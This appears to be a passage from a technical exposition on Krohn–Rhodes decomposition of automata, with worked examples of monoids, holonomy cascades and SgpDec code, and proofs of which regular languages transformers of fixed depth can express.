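Start with the map of the empty string and follow each map by each input symbol, keeping every new map, until nothing new appears. For the running example, with 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd", this takes eight products:

| Map | Where it sends 0 and 1 | Followed by a | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 0, 1 | a | b |
| a | 1, 0 | stay | b |
| b | 0, 0 | ba | b |
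| ba | 1, 1 | b | b |

There are $n^n$ maps from $n$ states to themselves, which is 3,125 for five states and 16,777,216 for eight. Three input symbols can generate all of them if one moves the states round in a single cycle, one exchanges two neighbours in that cycle, and one merges two states. Many automata generate far fewer. An eight-state model of a brain circuit with two competing populations of neurons, analysed in *Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs* (Dehghani, 2026), has a monoid of 326 elements.

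### Looking for groups

The monoid is aperiodic if every element $x$ satisfies $x^n = x^{n+1}$ for some $n$. Otherwise, the powers of some element eventually cycle through two or more values, and those values form a nontrivial group.

Deciding whether the monoid is solvable requires finding the whole groups inside it. Each group has an identity element $e$ with $e^2 = e$, and the largest group with that identity consists of the elements $x$ that satisfy $ex = xe = x$ and have some $y$ in the monoid with $xy = yx = e$. In the running example, the possible identities are "stay", b and ba. The largest group with identity "stay" contains "stay" and a, and is $\mathbb{Z}_2$, while b and ba each form a group alone. The monoid is therefore solvable but not aperiodic. In the six-element monoid of $(ab)^*$, the possible identities are 1, ab, ba and 0, and each forms a group alone.

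Checking only the input symbols can miss a group in the monoid, because a product of aperiodic elements need not be aperiodic. Suppose there are three states, and the symbol $x$ sends 1 to 2 and sends both 2 and 3 to 3, while $y$ sends 3 to 1 and leaves the other states alone. Both symbols are aperiodic, since $x^2 = x^3$ and $y = y^2$. But $xy$ sends 1 to 2 and sends both 2 and 3 to 1, and the powers of that map form a copy of $\mathbb{Z}_2$, as we saw earlier. The same thing happens in the brain circuit. Each of its four inputs, if repeated, drives every state to a fixed point, yet Dehghani found 49 elements of the monoid that are not aperiodic. The shortest comes from a string of two inputs. Applying this string once sends every state to one of two states in which the first population has won, and each further application switches between these two.

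#### Tests that avoid the whole monoid

The smallest class, R-trivial, has the easiest test. *On the Complexity of Properties of Transformation Semigroups* (2018) proves that a monoid of maps is R-trivial exactly when the state diagram has no cycles except loops from a state to itself. The running example and $(ab)^*$ both fail, since each minimal automaton can move back and forth between two states. If the diagram passes, we can number the states so that no symbol leads to a lower number. The first state has $n$ possible destinations, the second has $n-1$, and so on. The monoid therefore has at most $n!$ elements, or 40,320 for eight states. *Syntactic Complexity of R- and J-Trivial Regular Languages* (2012) gives this limit.

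To test for aperiodicity, we look for a different kind of cycle, one made by repeating a single string. In $(ab)^*$, the string abab goes round the cycle twice, but no string exchanges the cycle's two states, because ab returns the first state to itself and sends the second to the error state. According to *Deciding FO-definability of Regular Languages* (Kurucz, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2021), a language is not star-free exactly when some string $u$ moves a reachable state $q$ to a state that is not equivalent to $q$, and repeating $u$ eventually leads back to $q$. The test also works on non-minimal automata, because it ignores cycles among equivalent states, such as the one in the four-state ring above.

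A search for $u$ can avoid storing the monoid by guessing the states on the cycle, then guessing $u$ one symbol at a time while tracking where each of these states has gone. This takes little memory but can take a lot of time. In *Finite-automaton aperiodicity is PSPACE-complete*, Cho and Huynh (1991) proved that testing for aperiodicity is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns a machine with limited memory and its input into an automaton that is aperiodic exactly when the machine rejects the input. Kurucz and colleagues extended the proof to show that testing for solvable monoids is also PSPACE-complete.

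The test for solvability uses a criterion by Kaplan and Levy. A finite group is not solvable exactly when it contains elements $a$, $b$ and $c$ such that $abc$ is the identity, $a$ has order 2, $b$ has odd prime order, and $c$ has an order greater than 1 that shares no prime factor with the other two orders. The order of an element is the smallest number of repetitions that gives the identity. In $A_5$, let $a$ exchange 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and let $b$ send 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 1. Doing $a$ and then $b$ gives the cycle 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If $c$ is the inverse of that cycle, the orders of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 2, 3 and 5, so $A_5$ is not solvable.

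#### When the group only counts positions

A language can be in AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits without majority gates, even if its syntactic monoid contains a nontrivial group. Kurucz and colleagues give the exact condition, which comes from earlier work on circuits: for every length $t$, the maps of the strings of length exactly $t$ must contain no nontrivial group. The running example satisfies this condition because only strings of even length can produce the map "stay" and only strings of odd length can produce "switch", so no single length gives both. Every symbol after the last b is an a, so the number of a's after it equals its distance to the end of the string, and a circuit can find the last b and look up whether that distance is even.

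Parity fails the condition because the symbols 0 and 1 have the same length, one, but 0 acts as "stay" and 1 as "switch". The running example would also fail if its alphabet had a third symbol c that left the state unchanged. We would then have to count the a's, and the language would be outside AC0.

### Building the cascade

The monoid of the running example consists of the group $\mathbb{Z}_2$ and two constant maps, so the last step of the local-divisor proof gives the cascade described earlier: level 1 counts the a's modulo 2, and level 2 copies that count $p$ into $q$ at each b. To see that $p + q$ modulo 2 is the automaton's state after every string, we only need to check the two symbols. An a changes $p$ but not $q$, so the sum switches. A b makes $q$ equal to $p$, so the sum becomes 0. On the string aababaaa, starting from $p = q = 0$, the values are:

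| Symbol read | a | a | b | a | b | a | a | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: $p$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Level 2: $q$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State: $p + q$ mod 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last state is 1, so the string is not in the language. Three a's follow its last b.

For the $S_5$ word problem the cascade has no resets, because every input is a permutation. Level 1 is a bit $s$ that records whether the product so far is even or odd. Let $\tau$ be the permutation that exchanges 1 and 2. Every permutation is then $h\tau^s$ for exactly one even permutation $h$ and one bit $s$, and level 2 stores $h$. When the permutation $\sigma$ arrives, level 1 computes the new bit $s'$ and level 2 makes the update

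$$h' = h \cdot \tau^{s}\,\sigma\,\tau^{s'}.$$

The factor that multiplies $h$ is always even, so level 2 stays in $A_5$. For example, suppose the inputs are $\tau$ and then the swap of 2 and 3. After $\tau$, the bit is 1 and $h$ is the identity. After the second input, the bit is 0 and $h$ is the product of the two swaps, which sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1. The pieces are thus $\mathbb{Z}_2$ and the simple group $A_5$.

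| Language | States | Maps | Class | Cascade, level 1 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of a's after the last b is even | 2 | 4 | Solvable | Counter modulo 2, reset |
| $(ab)^*$ | 3 | 6 | Aperiodic | Reset, reset |
| Binary multiples of 3, read from the right | 3 | 6 | Solvable | Counter modulo 2, counter modulo 3 |
| $S_5$ word problem | 120 | 120 | All finite monoids | Counter modulo 2, $A_5$ |

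The second and third languages have automata of the same size and monoids of the same size but different pieces, so size doesn't determine a language's class. For the third language, the cascade is the six-state automaton that Straubing and Weil started from. Level 1 tracks the number of digits modulo 2, and level 2 tracks the remainder. We merged states to find out which pieces the language needs, but the cascade built from those pieces has the states that merging removed.

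### The holonomy method

Most software for larger automata uses the holonomy method, which H. Paul Zeiger developed in the 1960s. For each input string, the method finds the set of states the automaton could be in after reading that string from an unknown starting state. It collects all these sets, along with the full set of states and the single states. The tiles of a set with more than one state are the largest collected sets strictly inside it. Some strings map the set onto itself and permute its tiles, and these permutations form its holonomy group. Starting from the full set, each level of the cascade narrows the current set to one of its tiles, until a single state remains.

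Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv (2015), in *Computational Holonomy Decomposition of Transformation Semigroups*, explain that the term "holonomy" comes from differential geometry, where carrying a vector around a closed curve can change the vector's direction. In the decomposition, a sequence of reversible maps can likewise return a set to itself with its tiles in a different order.

In the running example, the tiles of the full set are the two single states, and the symbol $a$ exchanges them, so the method finds $\mathbb{Z}_2$ immediately. For $(ab)^*$, call the states 0, 1 and "error". After reading $a$, the automaton can only be in 1 or "error", and after reading $b$, only in 0 or "error". These two sets are the tiles of the full set. Level 1 therefore stores the last symbol, and level 2 stores whether there has been an error. No string permutes any tiles, so both levels are resets, and the result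 is the cascade given earlier for this language.

#### The elevator automaton

An elevator serves $n$ floors and has the inputs "up", which does nothing at the top floor, and "down", which does nothing at the bottom. This automaton is aperiodic because neither input reverses the order of two floors. If a string moves the elevator to a higher floor, repeating the string therefore cannot bring it back down. Liu and colleagues call this automaton a gridworld and note that it is an extreme case for the holonomy method. They credit the name "elevator" and the observation to Oded Maler.

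The reason lies in the sets of floors where the elevator could be after a given input string. After one "up", it can be anywhere except the bottom floor, and after one "down", anywhere except the top. Longer strings produce every block of neighbouring floors. A block of $m$ floors has two tiles, one without its top floor and one without its bottom floor. The blocks shrink by one floor per level, so the cascade has $n-1$ levels with two values each. This gives $2^{n-1}$ combinations of values for only $n$ floors, or 524,288 combinations for 20 floors. Level 1 stores the last input. Level 2 changes only when the same input arrives twice in a row, and the later levels depend on longer patterns.

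Maler and Pnueli (1990), in *Tight Bounds on the Complexity of Cascaded Decomposition of Automata*, gave an algorithm whose output is at most exponentially larger than the automaton. They also found a family of automata for which even the smallest cascade of resets is exponentially large, measured by the total number of transitions across its levels. As an application, they translated star-free automata into temporal logic formulas of exponential size, whereas earlier translations had no such bound.

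#### Software

*Algebraic hierarchical decomposition of finite state automata* presented the first computer implementations of the theorem, about forty years after its publication. The current package is SgpDec, which runs in the computer algebra system GAP, and Egri-Nagy, Mitchell and Nehaniv (2015), in *SgpDec*, give the commands for a holonomy decomposition. GAP describes a map by listing the destination of each state and numbers the states from 1, so the input for the running example is:

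```
a := Transformation([2,1]);
b := Transformation([1,1]);
H := HolonomyCascadeSemigroup(Semigroup([a,b]));
DisplayHolonomyComponents(SkeletonOf(H));
```

For the eight-state brain circuit, Dehghani used SgpDec to find fifteen components on seven levels. Two of the components have a nontrivial group.

There are algorithms for computing the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, so Liu and colleagues' description of it as non-constructive is wrong if taken literally. The local-divisor proof and the holonomy method are both recursive procedures for finding it, and SgpDec implements one of them. Liu and colleagues compare the situation to knowing that a number has prime factors without having a way to find them, but trial division finds the prime factors of any number, if slowly. The decomposition can be exponentially large, however, and the early theory gave no estimate of its size, as Maler points out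 in *Abstracts of Unpublished Manuscripts* with a quotation from Ginzburg's 1968 textbook. Liu and colleagues' main point, that training found working networks although nobody had computed a decomposition for them, does not depend on this description.

### Krohn–Rhodes complexity

The Krohn–Rhodes complexity of a monoid is the least number of group levels in any cascade for it. Aperiodic monoids have complexity 0, and nontrivial groups have complexity 1. The monoid of all maps on $k$ states has complexity $k-1$, so complexity has no upper bound (Margolis, Rhodes and Schilling, 2024, *Decidability of Krohn–Rhodes complexity for all finite semigroups and automata*).

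Any explicit cascade gives an upper bound on the complexity. Another bound comes from sorting the monoid's elements into classes, where two elements share a class if each can be turned into the other by multiplying on the left and right. The complexity is at most the length of the longest descending chain of classes that contain nontrivial groups. In the running example, "stay" and a form one class, and b and ba form the other. Only the first contains a nontrivial group, so the bound is 1, which is the exact complexity. The bound can also be far too high. For the monoid of all one-to-one maps between subsets of $k$ states, the chain has length $k-1$, but the complexity is 1 for every $k$ above 1. *The Margolis-Rhodes Monoid of a Graph* uses a different bound, which is that the complexity is at most $m$ if no map sends more than $m$ states to the same state.

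Proving that a bound is exact requires ruling out every cascade with fewer groups, and there are infinitely many. So for more than fifty years, mathematicians did not know whether any algorithm could compute the complexity of every finite monoid. Margolis and colleagues proved in 2024 that one can.

The proof first replaces the semigroup by an image $S$ that has the same complexity and acts on pairs $(g, b)$, where $g$ belongs to a group $G$. Ignoring $g$ gives a smaller semigroup that acts on the values of $b$ alone. Its complexity is either the same as that of $S$ or one less, depending on whether $G$ needs a level of its own. An older result, the Presentation Lemma, shows that deciding between these cases amounts to deciding whether a suitable auxiliary semigroup $T$ exists. To test for complexity 1, $T$ has to be aperiodic, and there is no obvious limit on its size. The same three mathematicians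 found a computable limit in an earlier paper, *Decidability of Krohn-Rhodes Complexity 1 for Finite Semigroups and Automata* (2021). This limit reduces the search to finitely many candidates. The 2024 paper handles higher complexities by induction.

Other mathematicians have been cautious about the result. The survey *Pseudovarieties of semigroups* (2025) describes the solution as announced and says it will be a remarkable achievement once confirmed. Margolis, Rhodes and Schilling outlined the proof in *Complexity of Finite Semigroups*, published in *Semigroup Forum* in October 2025. Its abstract describes the two proof papers as submitted. *Aperiodic Flows on Finite Semigroups II* (Margolis and Rhodes, 2026) treats the question as settled and reduces the test for complexity 1 to monoids of a much simpler form. In September 2026, *The Margolis-Rhodes Monoid of a Graph* still cited both proof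 papers as preprints.

Krohn–Rhodes complexity matters less for neural networks than for algebra. It counts groups regardless of which groups they are, so parity and the $S_5$ word problem both have complexity 1, although a constant-depth circuit with majority gates can easily compute parity and probably can't solve the $S_5$ word problem. One can also build a cascade without knowing the complexity.

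### Levels and layers

A network may need fewer layers than a cascade has levels. The holonomy cascade for the elevator has $n-1$ levels, but Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers can simulate the elevator for any number of floors. The transformer does this by finding the last time the elevator was at the top or bottom. Unlike a cascade of small automata, attention can use the whole string so far in one step.

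The number of levels in a cascade can also underestimate the number of layers a transformer needs. $A_5$ takes a single level, but if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer with fixed depth, polynomial width and log precision can implement that level on inputs of every length. A cascade gives an upper bound on the number of layers only once we know how many layers each of its pieces takes.

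## Building a cascade out of transformer layers

A transformer can implement a reset with one layer. One layer is also enough for a counter modulo $p$ if the network can grow with the length of the string. The known construction for a single network that counts on strings of every length has eight layers. Stacking resets and counters gives a transformer for any regular language whose syntactic monoid is solvable, though often not the shallowest one.

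### Resets: attending to the last write

The state of a reset is the value that the last overwriting symbol wrote, so an attention head only has to find that symbol and copy its value. Liu and colleagues do this by giving position $j$ the score

$$s_j = c\left(\frac{j}{T} - k_j\right),$$

where $T$ is the length of the string, $c$ is a large number, and $k_j$ is 1 if the symbol at $j$ means "keep" and 0 if it is a write. Every write scores above 0 and every "keep" scores 0 or less. Later writes score higher than earlier ones, so the last write wins. If there has been no write yet, the head picks the most recent "keep", and the construction makes every "keep" carry the start state as its value.

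Softmax still gives the other positions a little weight. The winning score exceeds every other score by at least $c/T$, so the total error in the weights is at most $2Te^{-c/T}$. If the states are numbered from 1 to $|Q|$, setting $c = T\ln(16|Q|T)$ keeps the error in the copied value below about 1/8, which the feedforward network can remove by rounding. For two states and 100 symbols, $c$ is about 807. The weights in the attention layer therefore have to grow slightly faster than the length of the string.

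Hard attention avoids this growth, and one layer is again enough. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a write a score of 1 and a "keep" a score of 0, then adds a tie-breaker between 0 and 1 that increases with position.

Both versions need enough bits to tell positions apart. With a fixed number of bits, there are only finitely many tie-breakers, so some positions in long strings get equal scores. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* replaces flip-flops with smaller pieces, including the write-once monoid $U_1$, which is easier to implement because the order of the writes doesn't matter. A head only has to detect whether a 0 has occurred, which softmax attention can do in one layer even at fixed precision.

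### Counters: averaging and reducing

If all scores are equal, a causal attention head averages the values so far. Suppose each a has value 1 and every other symbol has value 0. After $t$ symbols, of which $n_t$ are a's, the head outputs $n_t/t$. This average alone does not determine the count, because 1/2 could mean one a in two symbols or fifty in a hundred.

Liu and colleagues remove the dependence on $t$ with an extra symbol at the start of the string. Each real symbol has score 0, so it contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax total. At position $t$, the extra symbol has score $\ln(2T - t)$ and contributes $2T - t$. The total is always $2T$, and since the extra symbol has value 0, the head outputs $n_t/2T$ at every position. For a counter modulo $p$, each input can be any integer from 0 to $p-1$, and the head outputs the sum of the inputs so far divided by $2T$.

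The feedforward network then reduces the sum modulo $p$ with a lookup table. For each possible sum, four hidden units produce a bump that equals 1 at that sum and 0 at the others. The output adds up the bumps, each multiplied by the remainder for its sum. This takes up to $4pT$ hidden units, or 800 for parity on strings of 100 symbols. It is the only part of Liu and colleagues' general construction that needs more units as $T$ grows, and a periodic activation function would remove that dependence. For parity, a cosine activation could compute $(1 - \cos \pi n)/2$, which is 0 when the sum $n$ is even and 1 when it is odd.

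### Passing earlier levels on to later ones

Each automaton in the cascade gets its own coordinates in the vector at every position, and one more coordinate holds the input symbol. The layers for each automaton write only to its coordinates. Residual connections carry the other coordinates through unchanged, so these layers can read the input symbol and the states of all the earlier automata. Before the layers for each new automaton, a feedforward network uses a lookup table to find the input that automaton should receive. The table is finite because there are finitely many symbols and states.

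In a cascade, level 2 needs the state that level 1 had before the current symbol, but the vector at position $t$ holds the state after it. If the earlier levels only permute their states, the network can recover the old states from the new ones and the current symbol. It cannot do this for a reset, which erases the old state. In the cascade for $(ab)^*$, for example, level 1 stores the last symbol, and level 2 checks whether the new symbol repeats it. Once level 1 has processed position $t$, it has replaced the previous symbol with the one at $t$.

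An attention head can fix this by fetching level 1's state from position $t-1$. The composition proofs by Liu and colleagues and in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* both omit this step, but the omission doesn't invalidate either result. Liu and colleagues already place a layer with unused attention between levels, so the extra head adds no depth. In the other construction, the step adds at most one layer for each level after the first.

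### The running example in two layers

For the language "the number of a's after the last b is even", level 1 is a counter $p$ and level 2 is a reset $q$ that copies $p$ at each b. A b does not change $p$, so the old and new values agree and the timing problem does not arise. On the string aababaaa, with $T = 8$, the network computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
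| Symbol | a | a | b | a | b | a | a | a |
| Number of a's so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Layer 1 attention | 1/16 | 2/16 | 2/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 4/16 | 5/16 | 6/16 |
| Layer 1 feedforward: $p$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Position of the last b | none | none | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Layer 2 attention: $q$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2 feedforward: $p$ XOR $q$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

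The first feedforward network also computes each position's value for layer 2, which is $p$ if the symbol is b and 0 if it is a. At the last position, the layer 2 scores before multiplication by $c$ are −7/8, −6/8, 3/8, −4/8, 5/8, −2/8, −1/8 and 0. The head therefore selects position 5 and copies $q = 1$.

XOR adds two bits modulo 2, so it is 1 when they differ. Two hidden units can compute it as $|p - q|$. The last value is 1, so the network rejects the string, whose last b has three a's after it.

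Liu and colleagues use the same pattern for any automaton whose symbols either permute the states or send them all to one state. Let $g_t$ be the product of all the permutations up to position $t$, and let $r$ be the position of the last reset, which set the state to $x$. The current state is

$$x \cdot g_r^{-1} g_t.$$

The network first computes the products $g_t$, then fetches $x$ and $g_r$ from position $r$, and finally cancels the effect of everything before the reset. In the running example, $g_t$ is $p$ and $g_r$ is $q$. Their general version puts the last step in its own layer, so it would use three layers here.

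### Constant depth for every solvable automaton

The groups in a solvable automaton break up into counters modulo primes, and Liu and colleagues show how to combine them. The token on a ring from the first section is a simple case. One layer tracks the direction, a feedforward network turns each "advance" into +1 or −1, and another layer adds these numbers modulo 3.

Some solvable groups, such as the eight-element quaternion group, do not split into two independent groups in this way. For these, the network keeps a separate copy of the normal subgroup $N$ for each element of the quotient. The copies run in parallel, so they make the network wider but not deeper. Each additional counter adds at most three layers, so a solvable group $G$ needs at most $3\log_2|G|$ layers.

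Their Theorem 2 combines these groups with resets. For every solvable automaton with states $Q$ and every length $T$, some transformer outputs the correct state at each position of every string of length $T$. Its size is bounded as follows:

| Quantity | Bound | Growth with $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | $O(\lvert Q\rvert^2\log\lvert Q\rvert)$ | None |
| Embedding dimension | $2^{O(\lvert Q\rvert\log\lvert Q\rvert)}$ | None |
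| Attention width | $2^{O(\lvert Q\rvert\log\lvert Q\rvert)}$ | None |
| Feedforward width | $\lvert Q\rvert^{O(2^{\lvert Q\rvert})} + 2^{O(\lvert Q\rvert\log\lvert Q\rvert)}\,T$ | Linear |
| Bits per number | $O(\log T)$ | Logarithmic |

The depth bound comes from the holonomy method, whose cascade has at most $|Q|$ levels. The automata within a level run in parallel. Each has at most $|Q|$ states, so its groups have at most $|Q|!$ elements, and it takes on the order of $|Q|\log|Q|$ layers. Multiplying by the number of levels gives a total depth on the order of $|Q|^2\log|Q|$.

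The first term in the feedforward width comes from the lookup tables between levels. The cascade can contain $2^{|Q|}$ automata with up to $|Q|$ states each, so a table may need $|Q|^{2^{|Q|}}$ entries, one for each combination of states.

These bounds are too large to be practical. The explicit depth bound, $3|Q|^2\log_2|Q| + 7|Q|$, gives 26 layers for a two-state automaton like the running example and 209 for a five-state one. With five states, a table could have $5^{32}$ entries for each input symbol, or about $2 \times 10^{22}$. But there are only 9,765,625 different transition rules for five states and two input symbols, so 24 bits are enough to specify any of them. Liu and colleagues note that the width bounds might be improvable, and that counting the possible automata gives only a polynomial lower bound in $|Q|$ on the number of parameters.

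The theorem covers every automaton with at most four states, because all groups of permutations of four objects are solvable. It does not cover all automata with five states, since permutations of five states can generate $A_5$, which is not solvable. Transformers with constant depth, polynomial width and log precision cannot simulate the automata that generate $A_5$ unless TC0 equals NC1. Liu and colleagues give 60 states as the smallest case that is not solvable, but 60 is the number of elements of $A_5$, which can act on as few as five states.

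### Shallower networks than the cascade suggests

#### Logarithmic depth for every automaton

If the depth may grow with the string's length $T$, no decomposition is necessary. In Theorem 1, Liu and colleagues construct a transformer with $\lceil\log_2 T\rceil$ layers for any automaton, solvable or not. Each position stores a map from states to states, written as a list of destinations. In the first layer, each position composes its map with the one from the position before. The second layer uses the map from two positions back, the third uses the map from four back, and so on, so the stretch of string that each map covers doubles with every layer.

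Three layers are enough for aababaaa. The last position starts with the map of a, which is "switch". After layer 1 it has the map of aa, which is "stay". After layer 2 it has the map of baaa, which is "go to odd". Layer 3 fetches the map of the first four symbols from position 4 and composes the two maps. The result is still "go to odd", since the b in the second half cancels the effect of everything before it.

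The network finds a position a fixed distance back by placing the positions around a circle and rotating the query by the corresponding angle. When the sequence is long, neighbouring points on the circle are close together, so the attention weights have to be large here too. The network's other sizes are small, with $2|Q| + 2$ embedding dimensions, two attention heads per layer, and a feedforward width of order $|Q|^2$. A network with 20 layers and 12 embedding dimensions can follow one of five objects through a million permutations.

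Theorem 2 gives a constant depth, but the constant can be very large. For an automaton with five states, its bound of 209 layers is lower than $\log_2 T$ only if the string has more than $2^{209}$ symbols. At realistic lengths, the general Krohn–Rhodes construction therefore gives a weaker depth bound than simple doubling. Both theorems give only upper bounds, so solvable automata may need fewer layers.

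#### Two attention layers for the elevator

Theorem 3 shows that two layers are enough to track an elevator with any number of floors. The first layer adds up the moves, with +1 for "up" and −1 for "down", as if the building had no top or bottom. This sum differs from the true floor once the elevator has tried to go past either end. The second layer corrects it by finding the last time the elevator was at the top or bottom.

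Suppose there are four floors, numbered 0 to 3, and the elevator starts at 0. The moves are up, up, up, up, down, down:

| Move | up | up | up | up | down | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of moves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| True floor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The network scans back from the end until it has found four different sums, the number of floors, which here takes it to the first move. In this stretch, the highest sum last occurs at the fourth move and the lowest at the first. The highest is more recent, so the elevator was at the top after the fourth move. The sum has fallen by 2 since then, so the elevator is now on floor $3 - 2 = 1$.

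The method works because the sum rose by 3 between its lowest and highest values. During that rise, the elevator either climbed through every floor or ran into the top, and in both cases it was at the top when the sum last peaked. The same argument applies to the bottom if the lowest sum is more recent. To get enough different sums, the construction adds "down" moves at the start, which have no effect on an elevator at the bottom.

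Attention can do this search in parallel. With $n$ floors, the second layer has $2n-1$ heads. Each head searches for the most recent position whose sum differs from the current sum by a particular amount, from $-(n-1)$ to $n-1$. The feedforward network compares the positions they find.

"Depth 2" therefore counts attention layers only. The final comparison requires finding the smallest of $n$ numbers. To do this, an ordinary feedforward network needs either about $\log n$ layers or a width exponential in $n$. A max-pooling layer, which directly outputs the largest of its inputs, would avoid both. The width also grows with $T$, unless the network has periodic activations.

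Correctly nested brackets are a similar case. If the nesting depth is at most $D$, the general construction would give a transformer of depth $2^D$, but Liu and colleagues cite a construction by Yao and colleagues (2021) that uses only two layers.

Even the running example can be computed with one layer instead of two, because the number of a's after the last b equals the distance from that b to the current position. If the position encoding includes a bit for whether each position is odd or even, a single head can copy that bit from the last b, and the feedforward network can compare it with the current position's bit.

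### One network for strings of every length

Liu and colleagues' Theorem 2 allows a different network for each $T$. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves in its Theorem 2 that, for any solvable monoid, one transformer with fixed weights, averaging hard attention and log precision solves the word problem on strings of every length. Only the number of bits in the intermediate results grows with the length of the string.

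The counter is the hard part because a fixed-size lookup table can't contain every possible count. One attention head can compute $n_t/t$, and another can compute $1/t$ by averaging a mark on the first symbol. The vector $(n_t/t,\, 1/t)$ points in the same direction as $(n_t, 1)$, so layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length, can cancel the factor $1/t$. Proofs about transformers often use this trick, known as the layer-norm hash, to represent whole numbers.

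The network then has to reduce $n_t$ modulo $p$. This would be easy if the position encoding included each position's remainder modulo $p$, because position $t$ could attend to position $n_t$ and copy its remainder. In the running example, the counts are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the head would attend to those positions and copy the remainders 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, which are the values of $p$ in the table above. The causal mask would allow this, because the number of a's so far never exceeds the current position.

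The paper uses the "division lemma" of Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) instead of assuming such an encoding. The lemma computes $n \bmod p$ at position $t$ in seven layers if $n \le t$. The counting layer brings the total to eight layers for every prime $p$.

For primes above 2, the sum of the inputs can exceed the position $t$. For example, after a counter modulo 3 reads the inputs 2, 2, 2 and 1, the sum is 7 but $t$ is 4. The network therefore counts each input value separately, so that no count exceeds $t$. In this example it counts one 1 and three 2s. Modulo 3 these counts are 1 and 0, so the total is $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0 = 1$, which is also the remainder when 7 is divided by 3. The network computes the counts in parallel, so they add no layers.

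The paper's Lemma 2 then stacks the pieces, and the depth of the whole is the sum of the depths of the levels. A reset with two values takes one layer and a counter takes eight, so a cascade of $k$ pieces, of which $r$ are counters, takes

$$k + 7r$$

layers, apart from any that fetch earlier states. The running example has $k = 2$ and $r = 1$, which gives nine layers. The token on a ring has two counters and needs 16. The elevator with 20 floors has 19 resets and needs 19 layers.

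This construction also qualifies a claim in *Rational Transductors* (2026), which proposes adding recurrent heads to a transformer. The paper assigns the groups in a Krohn–Rhodes cascade to the new heads because, it argues, standard self-attention fails to represent them uniformly, meaning with one network for all input lengths. However, averaging hard attention with log precision can represent counters modulo primes this way. It is an open question whether softmax attention with log precision can also handle every solvable monoid.

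As Liu and colleagues note, a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them, and they do not claim that their trained models use the constructions in their proofs. They did find some resemblance in models trained on a nine-state elevator, where some heads averaged over the whole prefix and others attended to the last visit to the top or bottom. A model that learned their counter could fail because its lookup table needs a correct entry for every count, and training gives the network no information about counts that never occur in the data. The fixed-weight network has no such table, but its proof does not show that gradient descent would find it rather than a solution that works only at the training lengths.

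## Proving what transformers cannot express

The constructions so far cover every regular language whose syntactic monoid is solvable. To prove that a transformer cannot express the remaining regular languages, one can turn it into a circuit and show that such circuits are too weak, or turn it into a cascade and work out which monoids the cascade can simulate. The circuit argument allows any position encoding, but for the hardest regular languages it depends on a conjecture. The cascade argument needs no conjecture and determines exactly which languages the transformers can express, but it applies to more restricted transformers.

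### From a transformer to a circuit

Liu and colleagues sketch why a TC0 circuit can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers and on the order of $\log T$ bits of precision, where $T$ is the length of the string.

Most operations in a transformer combine only a few numbers at a time. A string of length $T = 1{,}000$ needs about 10 bits per number, so the product of two numbers depends on 20 bits. A table of all $2^{20}$ cases has about $T^2$ rows, and a constant-depth circuit can look up the product with one AND gate per row and an OR gate over the rows.

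Long sums are the exception, because attention can sum as many as $T$ terms and a table for all of them would be far too large. Majority gates can compute these sums instead. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least $k$ of $T$ bits are 1, and the largest $k$ for which this is true is the count. Sums of multi-bit numbers need a more careful construction, which Liu and colleagues take from Reif and Tate (1992). A circuit of constant depth can then compute each layer, and therefore any fixed number of layers.

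*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* cites proofs that transformers stay in TC0 even when the number of bits of precision grows polynomially, not just logarithmically, with the input length. Transformers with unique hard attention stay in AC0. Each head only has to find the position that no other position beats, and a circuit can do this with comparisons and an AND gate, without majority gates.

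### Barrington's theorem

An NC1 circuit has a depth proportional to the logarithm of its input length. David Barrington proved in 1986 that multiplying permutations of five objects can compute any function that such a circuit computes.

The proof starts with a single AND gate. Let $\alpha$ be the cycle that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and let $\beta$ be the cycle that sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. For input bits $x$ and $y$, multiply four permutations from left to right:

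$$\alpha^{x}\,\beta^{y}\,\alpha^{-x}\,\beta^{-y}.$$

If $x$ is 0, only $\beta^y$ and its inverse remain, and they cancel. The same happens to the $\alpha$ terms if $y$ is 0. If both bits are 1, the product is the commutator $\alpha\beta\alpha^{-1}\beta^{-1}$, which sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. The product is therefore a five-object cycle when $x$ AND $y$ is true, and the identity otherwise. A commutator equals the identity exactly when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ commute.

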